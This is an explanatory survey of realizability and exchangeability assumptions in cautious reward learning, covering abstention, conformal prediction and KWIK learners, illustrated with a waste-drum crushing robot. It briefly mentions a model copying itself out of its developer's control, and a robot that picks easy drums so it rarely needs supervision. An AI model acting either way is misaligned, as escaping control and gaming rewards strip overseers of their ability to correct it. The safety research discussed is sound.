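# Realizability assumptions in pessimistic and "knows what it knows" reward learning

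## Learning what people want, and what a guarantee can rest on

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers a goal from human behaviour or judgement instead of starting with one that a programmer wrote. A robot can learn this way from a person who guides its arm, and developers of language models use the method to turn people's opinions of sample answers into a training signal. The inferred goal may be wrong, especially in situations unlike those the system learned from. Researchers have therefore designed learners that act cautiously when unsure. Some decline to answer, some plan for the worst case among the goals they have not ruled out, and some hand the decision to a mentor, meaning a person or a trusted policy.

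Many of these designs come with proofs of an upper limit on how often the system will make a serious mistake or need help. Most of the proofs assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses the system started with. Others assume that new cases resemble old ones in a statistical sense called exchangeability. Either assumption can fail. Realizability is especially likely to fail when a system revises its picture of the world, because what the designers meant may then depend on facts that none of the original hypotheses include.

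### Rewards, hypotheses and a yard full of waste drums

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and higher numbers go to what people prefer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe two main sources of data for learning one. With demonstrations, an expert acts, and the learner looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense (inverse reinforcement learning). With comparisons, a person sees two options and picks one. The usual model of that choice, for actions a and b in situation s, is

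P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If two options have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either, and if one option's reward is higher by 2, the person chooses it about 88% of the time. The learner adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For a language model, s is a prompt, a and b are two answers to it, and the learned r scores new answers during further training. The simplest data are labels, where a person marks each case acceptable or unacceptable and the learner has to predict the marks correctly on new cases.

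A learner considers only a limited set of candidate reward functions, concepts or world models, called its hypothesis class, H. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give a robot arm candidates of the form R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists features such as the distance to the stove or to a person, and w holds one weight per feature. Someone who shows the arm how to carry a knife across a kitchen may always keep it off the stove but be careless about bystanders. Their method directs questions at the neglected feature. However, it needs a list of candidate features at the outset, and it can't learn a weight for a feature missing from φ.

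Features are part of the system's world model, which is the set of variables and laws it uses to describe situations. For example, a robot at a depot decides which waste drums may go into a crusher. Its world model has two yes/no features, whether a drum is leaking and whether it is labelled hazardous, so there are four possible descriptions of a drum. A rule assigns "crush" or "don't crush" to each description, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. These rules form the robot's hypothesis class. The supervisors want the robot to track an intended concept, "harmless to crush", and they label a batch of training drums accordingly, with a yes for drums that are neither leaking nor labelled hazardous and a no for all others. One of the sixteen rules matches every label.

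Later, some drums arrive with contents that react under pressure, and crushing one could start a fire. The robot has no feature for reactivity. Every drum in its training data was non-reactive, so the labels contain no information about this danger.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it later meets. Textbook theory mostly excludes it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that the standard definition of successful learning assumes training and test examples come from the same source, and that rigorous results usually depend on this assumption. Without it, good performance in training implies little about performance on later cases. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the concern that infinitely many functions can match the training data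 and still differ elsewhere.

One remedy is to allow a third answer, abstention (usually written ⊥), which means declining to answer or act. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) traces the theory back to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and abstentions. A robot that answers ⊥ to every drum never crushes a dangerous one but also does no work, so a useful guarantee has to limit abstentions as well as errors. Montasser cites proofs about a learner that faces random cases mixed with cases inserted by an opponent. If the learner does not know the distribution of the random cases, then for some very simple hypothesis classes every algorithm must make on the order of √T errors or √T needless abstentions in T rounds, even when one of the learner's hypotheses is perfectly right. For 10,000 drums, √T is 100.

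### Whether the truth is in the class

The target c is the rule or reward function that the designers intend. Realizability means that c is a member of H. Diochnos states this for a whole family C of possible targets as C ⊆ H, meaning that whichever concept in C is the right one, H contains a hypothesis that agrees with it on every possible input. A weaker version requires only that some h in H has zero probability of error on cases from a single distribution D. Such an h may disagree with c on any input that D never produces. The robot's best rule meets this weaker condition on its non-reactive training drums, and a flawless training record is evidence only for the weaker condition.

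For a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over its hypotheses and updates on evidence, realizability means that the true environment starts with a probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes what is still guaranteed without realizability. The learner still predicts nearly as well as any hypothesis h in its class. Its total logarithmic loss (a score that punishes confident mistakes) exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the initial probability of h. If sixteen hypotheses start with equal probability, this bound is four bits. The learner's other conclusions have no comparable guarantee. Its probabilities can oscillate forever, its estimates of hidden quantities can be bad, and it can get causes wrong.

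Approximate realizability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that some member of H be within a stated error of the truth. How one measures that error matters a good deal. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) requires some member to come within κ of the true label probability at every input. The guarantee holds only if κ is no larger than the target accuracy, because κ adds to the final error. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses the same kind of worst-case measure. Only one lemma in that analysis uses realizability, and a version with an extra error term can replace it.

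*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an average, the smallest expected squared gap between a member of H and the true reward. Its bound for ordinary regression with a finite class includes a term of twice that gap, which more data does not shrink. Learning from differences between actions makes some gaps harmless, because it cancels any missed part of the reward that is the same for every action in a given situation. But the average can be small even when the class makes an error that matters for safety. If the best of the sixteen rules is wrong about one drum in 10,000, its average squared error is 0.0001, while its worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

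The agnostic setting drops the assumption altogether, so no member of H need be right or even nearly right. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines success in this setting as doing almost as well as the best concept in the class. Montasser proves a guarantee of this kind for a learner that can abstain. Over T rounds, its needless abstentions and its excess errors over the best hypothesis can both grow as slowly as T^(2/3), up to factors that depend on the class and on log T. This guarantee does not rule out fires at the depot, because it limits only the errors beyond those of the best hypothesis. If following the best of the sixteen rules means crushing reactive drums, a robot can crush them too without making any excess errors.

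Agnostic learning can also require far more data. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers learners that may ask an expert which action to take. When the expert's policy is in the learner's class, asking the expert lets the learner avoid a data requirement that grows with the complexity of the class. A lower bound shows that this advantage disappears when the expert's policy is outside the class. According to the paper, it is unreasonable to assume that human annotators' policies belong to a class of neural networks.

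Identifiability is a separate matter of whether unlimited data would leave only one candidate reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f from reward functions to data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. For example, adding 5 to every reward in the comparison model above leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so it doesn't change any choice. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions that fit, and this ambiguity can cause failures in another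 environment.

A class can have either property without the other. If the training batch had contained no leaking drums, four of the sixteen rules would fit every label, and the right one could be among them without anyone knowing which it was. With all four descriptions in the batch, only one rule fits the labels, and it is wrong about some reactive drums. Researchers have studied ambiguity since Ng and Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they have done much less research on how far the method tolerates wrong assumptions about the person who supplies the data.

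No general test can establish whether a class contains the truth. The proof in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) uses a class with a single member, which predicts 1/2 for every input. In one world, each label is a fresh toss of a fair coin, and 1/2 is the best prediction. In another, a coin toss fixed each input's label at 0 or 1 in advance, and the prediction 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 everywhere. If there are far more possible inputs than samples, inputs rarely repeat, so data from the two worlds look alike and no algorithm can tell them apart much better than by guessing.

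There are partial tests for whether any of a robot's hypotheses about what a person wants is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that a person pushes away from her body. The arm has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people, so it interprets the push as a preference about distance to the table and moves closer to the table. Keeping track of uncertainty does not prevent this mistake, because the robot assumes that one of its hypotheses is right. The paper proposes checking how efficient the push was. If a gentler push would have produced the same change in the known features, the person probably wanted something else. In recorded pushes from 12 people, the efficiency score was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was trying to correct.

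In the follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the biggest limitation is that a hypothesis class that doesn't contain the truth may still explain the human's input fairly well, in which case the robot mistakes the gap for slight noise. The drum robot is worse off because one of its rules explains the training labels with no noise at all.

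### The demand for zero serious errors

The standard criterion in ordinary learning theory, "probably approximately correct", requires only that, with high probability, the learned rule errs on less than a fraction ε of cases. At an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions include about a thousand errors. That is tolerable in film recommendations, but not where one error can burn down a depot. UK AISI raises the same concern about current AI systems. Training a system further on the cases it meets limits its average error, but single errors can still occur, and in automated AI research one error might be enough for a model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

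In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, explicitly called for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They had much more capable future systems in mind, so they also considered a method unsatisfactory if it worked only while the system stayed ignorant of some discoverable fact.

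One of their eight research topics was "inductive ambiguity identification", which means building a system that notices when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and that asks a person only then. They illustrate it with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does well, but only because the photographers had taken all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it had learned to measure brightness. A footnote gives a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once had a classifier that told bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud, and would ask. A Bayesian classifier might do this if it had a variable for the relevance of light levels.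 Taylor and colleagues write that the trick is "having the right variables", which they call quite difficult in practice, and the drum robot lacks one that it needs.

Two existing methods came close, but Taylor and colleagues found both inadequate. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case, and the set contains the true label in, say, 95% of cases. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of old and new cases is the same in every order. They considered this only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they considered a 95% guarantee useless where a single error could be highly undesirable. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning makes no such assumption about the cases. The learner answers only when all its surviving hypotheses agree and otherwise outputs ⊥, which it may do only a bounded number of times.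 It makes no critical errors under certain conditions, the main one being realizability. In 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that realizability holds. MIRI's talk on the agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, points out that hypotheses must be small enough for the learner to represent, and the actual universe is too large. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) makes the sharper objection that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, so it fails once the environment contains other agents of similar or greater power.

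Weaker assumptions were already available in 2016. An agnostic version of KWIK, by Szita and Szepesvári (2011), handles some cases in which no hypothesis is right, but the number of labels it needs from people may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. The MIRI talk suggests assuming a "grain of truth". Under this assumption, the system's prior Q may differ from the unknown correct prior P, provided that Q makes no labelling more than k times less likely than P does, where k is a constant. Formally, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every possible labelling f. This loosens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since Q must still give nonzero probability to every labelling that has nonzero probability under P.

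UK AISI lists a general version of this problem among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. The goal is an algorithm whose total losses, compared with the best available behaviour, grow more slowly than linearly with time, even though the environment contains irreversible traps and the truth may lie outside the hypothesis class.

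## Guarantees from exchangeability

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, works on top of any predictive model. It produces a set of labels, and the user chooses in advance how probable it should be that the set contains the true one. The proof of this guarantee relies on exchangeability, not realizability, but Taylor and colleagues thought the method too weak for safety.

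### Drums in any order

Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. At the depot, Zᵢ is everything the robot's sensors record about drum i, plus the supervisors' label for it. Exchangeability means that the next drum could just as easily have been among those the supervisors have already labelled.

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but dependent draws can be too. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give two other ways exchangeability can arise. One is drawing without replacement. If a yard holds 100 drums, ten of them leaking, and the robot takes them in random order, the first drum leaks with probability 1/10. If it leaks, the probability for the next falls to 9/99. The drums are dependent, but every order is equally likely. The other is a mixture.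 If a coin toss decides which of two factories supplies all of a year's drums, each drum gives information about the rest, but their order gives none. Exchangeability rules out a trend, such as drums becoming more dangerous over the year.

### The method and its proof

Suppose the robot's leak detector and label reader return graded readings, and a model uses them to estimate the probability that a drum is harmless to crush. The depot accepts an error rate α of 5%. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

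1. Fit the model on one batch of labelled drums and make no further changes to it.
2. Have supervisors label n = 99 fresh drums, the calibration set. Give each a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the true label. A harmless drum that the model rated 0.9 harmless scores 0.1, and a dangerous drum with the same rating scores 0.9.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.95 × 100, so the threshold q is the 95th smallest score.
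4. For a new drum, compute the score that each possible label would get, and put into the set every label that scores q or less.

When q is 0.7, a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.3. A drum rated 0.9 harmless gets the set {harmless}, and the robot crushes the drum. A drum rated 0.6 harmless gets both labels, and the robot calls a supervisor.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. Let V₁, …, V₉₉ be the calibration scores and V₁₀₀ the score of the new drum with its true label. The set contains the true label exactly when V₁₀₀ ≤ q, where q is the 95th smallest calibration score. Because the model stays fixed, the same formula scores every drum, so if the drums are exchangeable, the scores are too. Without ties, V₁₀₀ is therefore equally likely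 to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It is at most q exactly when it is one of the 95 smallest of all 100 scores, which has probability 95/100. Ties can only raise this probability. For general n and α, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The same arithmetic limits how small α can be. For an error rate below 1%, step 3 would require the 100th smallest of 99 scores, so the method sets q to infinity and every set contains both labels. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, the depot would have to label 999,999 drums.

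The proof uses exchangeability once, to show that all ranks are equally likely. It does not involve a hypothesis class, and it holds however bad the model is. A model that rates every drum 0.5 gives every label a score of 0.5, so q is 0.5 and every set contains both labels. The robot is never wrong, but it calls a supervisor for every drum. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a poor model leads to large, possibly infinite, sets, but coverage still holds. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies this to AI agents. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the system either covers an acceptable answer or abstains, even if the agent never produces an acceptable answer.

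Unlike methods that assume exchangeability, KWIK learning requires realizability, but Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that it allows even an adversary to choose the cases.

### What an average leaves open

The 95% coverage is an average over cases, so the errors can all fall on the most dangerous ones. Suppose 2% of drums are reactive, in the calibration set and afterwards, and the model confidently rates them harmless because they are dry and carry no hazard label. About two of the 99 calibration drums are reactive, and their scores are among the highest. The 95th smallest score, q, usually belongs to an ordinary drum, so the sets miss nearly every reactive drum while overall coverage stays at 95%. If 10% of drums are reactive, about ten of the calibration scores are very high, and q is one of them. About half of the drums that look safe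 then get both labels. The robot asks for help much more often, but it still crushes about half of the reactive drums, because the guarantee allows errors on 5% of all drums.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group of cases, which gives 95% coverage within each group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) argues that overall coverage does not ensure reliable predictions for subgroups. But the robot would have to know which group a new drum belongs to, and it has no sensor for reactivity. Calibrating separately by true label avoids that problem because the procedure tries each possible label for the new drum. The sets would then miss at most 5% of dangerous drums, on average. But if 40% of all drums are dangerous for other reasons and 2% are reactive, the reactive ones are only 4.8% of the dangerous drums, so the guarantee would still allow the robot to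 crush every reactive drum.

Without further assumptions, a method cannot guarantee coverage at each individual input and still give useful intervals. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman for predictions of a numerical quantity. If a method achieves the target coverage at almost every possible input, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at any input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which includes every input when measurements are continuous.

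The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and a depot has only one. If the drums are independent draws from one distribution, coverage for a particular set of 99 varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. *Learn then Bet* (2026) points out that exchangeability alone does not generally give any assurance about coverage for a particular calibration set. If a yard has exactly 100 drums and the robot calibrates on 99 chosen at random, the set for the last drum is right 95% of the time across all the ways of choosing that drum. But coverage for the actual calibration set is either 0 or 100%, because only one drum is left. When many drums follow, they all share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that hits and misses on future cases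 are also exchangeable. Over 10,000 drums, the expected number of misses is at most 500.

### From labels to rewards

Coverage is measured against the labels that supervisors would give, so if they would mistakenly call a reactive drum harmless, a prediction set that contains "harmless" counts as correct. The guarantee also does not identify the right reward function.

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (January 2026) observed that training language models on human preferences rarely included conformal methods, and proposed weighting the preference data by conformal estimates of reliability. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves coverage for any fixed policy when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Both papers concern observable answers rather than hidden rewards.

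Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, try to extend conformal guarantees from preference labels to rewards. They first build conformal sets for people's preferences between answers, with an error rate γ. Then, for each possible assignment of rewards to the answers, they use a model of human choice, such as the comparison formula σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), to compute the probability that a person's preference would fall inside the set. They keep every assignment that gives a probability of at least 1 − γ/α. If the choice model is right, they keep the true rewards with probability at least 1 − α. This is because, under the true rewards, the probability of a preference outside the set averages at most γ over cases, so it can exceed γ/α in at most a fraction α of them.

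The candidate rewards can be any numbers, so this construction needs no realizability assumption about the reward function, but it does assume that people choose as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues show that if the formula's choice probabilities differ from the real ones by Δ on average, the chance that the uncertainty set excludes the true rewards can rise to α(1 + Δ/γ). With α = 10% and γ = 1%, an average error of two percentage points raises this bound from 10% to 30%, and an error of nine points raises it to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. They also prove that the uncertainty sets can bias the trained policy in a way that more unlabelled data does not remove.

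### When later drums differ

Now suppose the calibration set contained no reactive drums, but 20% of later drums are reactive and the prediction set misses on all of them. Coverage for the other 80% is still 95%, so overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. In 10,000 drums there are 2,400 misses instead of 500, and 2,000 of them are reactive drums that go into the crusher. The prediction sets show no more uncertainty than before, so the robot's output gives no warning.

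*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new distribution. Available extensions either assume something about the distribution shift or give a weaker guarantee.

**A known change in the mix of cases.** Tibshirani and colleagues treat covariate shift, in which the descriptions x become more or less common but the probability of each label given x stays the same. They weight each calibration case by w(x), the probability of x in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one. Case i then counts for

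w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new case, whose own share goes to a score of infinity as a precaution. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. If leaking drums rise from 10% to 30% of arrivals, each leaking drum in the calibration set gets weight 3 and each of the others 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of cases. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated from unlabelled data raised it to 91.0%. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, for which a common rule of thumb is (Σw)²/Σw². For the leaking drums, a calibration set of 99 has an effective size of about 68.

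Weighting does not help with reactive drums. The robot's sensors cannot distinguish them from ordinary dry ones, so the probability of the label given the description has changed, and the method assumes that this probability is constant. Adding a reactivity sensor would not be enough, because the old probability of a reactive drum was zero. The ratio of new to old probability would be infinite, and the theorem excludes that case.

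**A small change of unknown form.** Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure how much coverage a shift can cost. They use total variation distance, d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, typically with higher weights for recent ones. If the cases are independent, coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most

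2 Σ wᵢ d_TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Unlike the method for covariate shift, this one needs no knowledge of how the distribution changed, and it loses no coverage if the data are exchangeable. But the bound can be loose. When 20% of later drums are reactive, the distance is 0.2, and with all weights equal to 1 the possible loss is about 40 percentage points. This guarantees only 55% coverage, although actual coverage is 76%. When all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, a simpler bound in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* limits the loss to the distance itself, which guarantees 75%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) describes a case in which Barber and colleagues' bound on the loss tends to 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.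 It offers a tighter bound based on a different distance. For any of these bounds, the depot would need to know roughly how large the shift is, and estimating total variation distance from samples alone is impractical.

Lower weights on old cases reduce the possible loss but make the sets larger. At a 5% error rate, every set contains all the labels unless the weights add up to at least 19. Setting all the weights to zero therefore eliminates the loss but makes the sets useless. The sets are also useless if each drum counts 10% less than the one after it, because the weights then never add up to more than 9.

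**Correcting after each error.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data arise. Their method adjusts the working error rate αₜ after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is now a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the value they used in experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so the two balance at one miss in 20. The proof is short. If αₜ drops below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ goes back up. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps then shows that, over T cases, the error rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). For 10,000 drums, starting at α₁ = 0.05, that is 1.9 percentage points.

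The method works well for forecasts of stock market volatility, where Gibbs and Candès found that it stayed close to its target error rate through the 2008 financial crisis while a fixed threshold did not. It suits a crushing robot badly because it needs the true label after every case and adjusts to a new danger only after the robot has missed it. If a run of reactive drums arrives, the robot may crush eleven in a row before αₜ falls below zero. After a long safe period, the working error rate rises again, because the method shrinks its sets when errors fall below the 5% target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, adds bounds for shorter periods, but these also apply to error rates rather than single errors.

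### Agents that choose their own cases

So far, the robot's actions have not affected which drums arrive. A robot that picks its own drums can break exchangeability even if the yard never changes. Suppose it is rewarded for each drum it crushes and learns to fetch drums from a corner where nearly all are dry and unlabelled, so that it seldom has to wait for a supervisor. If the reactive drums are in that corner, coverage could be much lower than 95% on the drums it fetches, even if it is 95% across the yard. People can also break exchangeability by reacting to the system. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that a tank classifier is in use, and compare this to spammers rewriting their messages to get past filters.

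Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that exchangeability is not strictly necessary. The rank argument needs only the probability that each of the n + 1 observed cases was the one to come last. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/(n + 1). In general, if f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence, the probability for case i is

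(sum of f over all orderings that put case i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Using these probabilities as weights restores coverage for any sequence that has such a density. But this requires knowing f and evaluating it for every ordering, and 100 drums have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. The calculation is easier when the agent itself causes the shift. If the probability of a label given the description stays constant, that part of f cancels, leaving the probability with which the agent chose each case, which its designers can compute. An exact calculation for the fifth drum the robot chooses after 99 random ones still involves about eleven billion terms, so Prinster and colleagues use an approximation that considers only the last few choices.

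In simulated protein design, where a model repeatedly proposes the next protein to measure, their approximation kept coverage above the target when standard conformal prediction fell below it. With a neural network as the predictor, some intervals were infinitely wide because the model had proposed proteins too different from its earlier data. They write that "to control is to change, but statistics requires consistency," and call this conflict the control-consistency dilemma.

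There is a further difficulty if the agent uses the sets to decide how to behave. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that picking a policy because its estimated risk is low favours policies whose risk happens to be underestimated, and this cancels the guarantee. Their solution starts from a policy π₀ that is already safe enough and a new policy π that promises better results. The agent follows a compromise, which takes action a in situation x with probability proportional to

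min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

An action that the safe policy takes rarely therefore stays fairly rare, and β controls how far the agent may depart from its earlier behavior. The method starts with a very small β and raises it as long as the risk estimated from reweighted safe-policy data is acceptable. The expected loss then stays below the chosen limit α plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration example hardly changes β.

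In a test on designing artificial sequences, over 80% of an unrestricted agent's proposals soon broke the constraints, while the method kept violations near whatever limit the user chose. Moderate limits also improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials, but these limits were above 60%, far too loose for a crusher. The guarantee is again an average over situations and calibration data. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable, so it covers changes in the agent's behaviour but not a new supplier who starts sending reactive drums.

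## Version spaces and learners that know what they know

KWIK learning relies on realizability instead of exchangeability, so its guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses the drums. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) designed the framework for agents that learn by exploring and whose actions affect which cases they meet next. *Reliable prediction*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes a use closer to reward learning. A system predicts how a person would answer a question and asks the person only when its prediction might be unreliable.

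### The protocol

The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks a target h* from H, and may pick the hardest one. Then four steps repeat.

1. The environment chooses any input x.
2. The learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥.
3. An answer must be within ε of the truth, h*(x). A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no label after answering.
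4. After ⊥, the learner sees the label, possibly with noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of ⊥s over the whole run must stay below a limit B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. This limit applies however long the run is, so a successful learner eventually answers every input. Li and colleagues add that the limit should hold even if h* lies outside H, although the answers need not be accurate in that case.

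KWIK combines features of two older models, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning and the mistake-bound model.

| Model | Who chooses the inputs | When labels arrive | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | a fixed distribution | for an initial batch | the share of later answers that are wrong |
| Mistake-bound | an opponent | after each wrong answer | the total number of wrong answers |
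| KWIK | an opponent | after each ⊥ | the total number of ⊥s, with every answer accurate |

Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have output ⊥. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can increase the limit exponentially. As Balsubramani puts it, a KWIK learner must recognise all the points where it might be wrong, and still answer a nontrivial number of others.

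### Ruling out hypotheses

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm, which works for any finite class if the labels contain no noise. The learner keeps a version space V, the set of hypotheses that no label has yet contradicted. V starts as H. For each input x, the learner computes what every hypothesis in V predicts. If they all agree, it outputs their shared prediction. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, sees the label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different label.

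Li and colleagues prove that the learner outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when two hypotheses in V disagree. They cannot both match the label, so each label removes at least one hypothesis. Once only one remains, no disagreement is possible, and the learner never outputs ⊥ again. Its other answers are always correct. All labels come from h*, so h* is never removed from V, and whenever the hypotheses in V agree, their common answer is h*(x).

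Suppose the depot's robot uses this algorithm with its sixteen rules, and the first drum is dry and carries no hazard label. Eight rules output "crush" and eight output "don't crush", so the robot asks. The supervisor says the drum is harmless, which leaves eight rules. Each new description halves the remaining rules, so one rule is left after four questions, compared with the general bound of fifteen. However, the robot has only memorised a table, because when the class contains every possible rule, the answer for one description gives no information about the others.

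A more restricted class lets the learner generalise. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the owner needs to answer ⊥ at most 89 times.

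Some infinite classes are also learnable. Li and colleagues describe an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and tries to find the lowest-cost of three routes. Each stretch of road has a known vector x of three features, and crossing it costs w · x. The agent does not know that w = (1, 2, 0), but it observes the cost of every stretch it crosses. It first takes the route with the fewest stretches. Four of its five stretches have features (1, 1, 1) and cost 3 each, and the fifth has features (1, 0, 0) and costs 1, for a total of 13.

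The weights (1, 1, 1) fit these observations perfectly, and ordinary regression might well produce them. They predict a cost of 14 for both other routes, so the agent would stay on the first route forever, even though the top route costs only 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. The bottom route has a stretch with features (0, 1, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0). Every w that fits the data gives this stretch a cost of 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route must cost 14. The top route has stretches with features (0, 0, 1), which no linear combination of the observed lists can produce, so their cost is unknown and the learner outputs ⊥. The agent tries that route, finds that these stretches cost 0, and can then solve for w. Each ⊥ leads to an observation whose feature list is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so with d features there are at most d ⊥s.

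This agent provisionally assumes that unknown stretches carry no penalty, which encourages it to try them. That is sensible when a bad route only wastes time, but a robot with a crusher should make the opposite assumption about anything unknown.

Noise makes learning slower, because one label can no longer rule out a hypothesis. Li and colleagues' bound, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), requires 185 tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads within ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). For linear functions, noise raises their bound from d to d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a counterpart to enumeration for K probabilistic models. It needs on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) ⊥s to predict within ε, and it too assumes that one of the K models is true.

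### The cost of never being wrong

Suppose a drum has 20 yes/no features, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible descriptions is dangerous. A mistake-bound learner can call every drum harmless until it is wrong once. That mistake reveals the dangerous description, but at the depot it also causes the fire. A KWIK learner has to ask about every description it has not seen before, which can take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 questions (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010, *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*).

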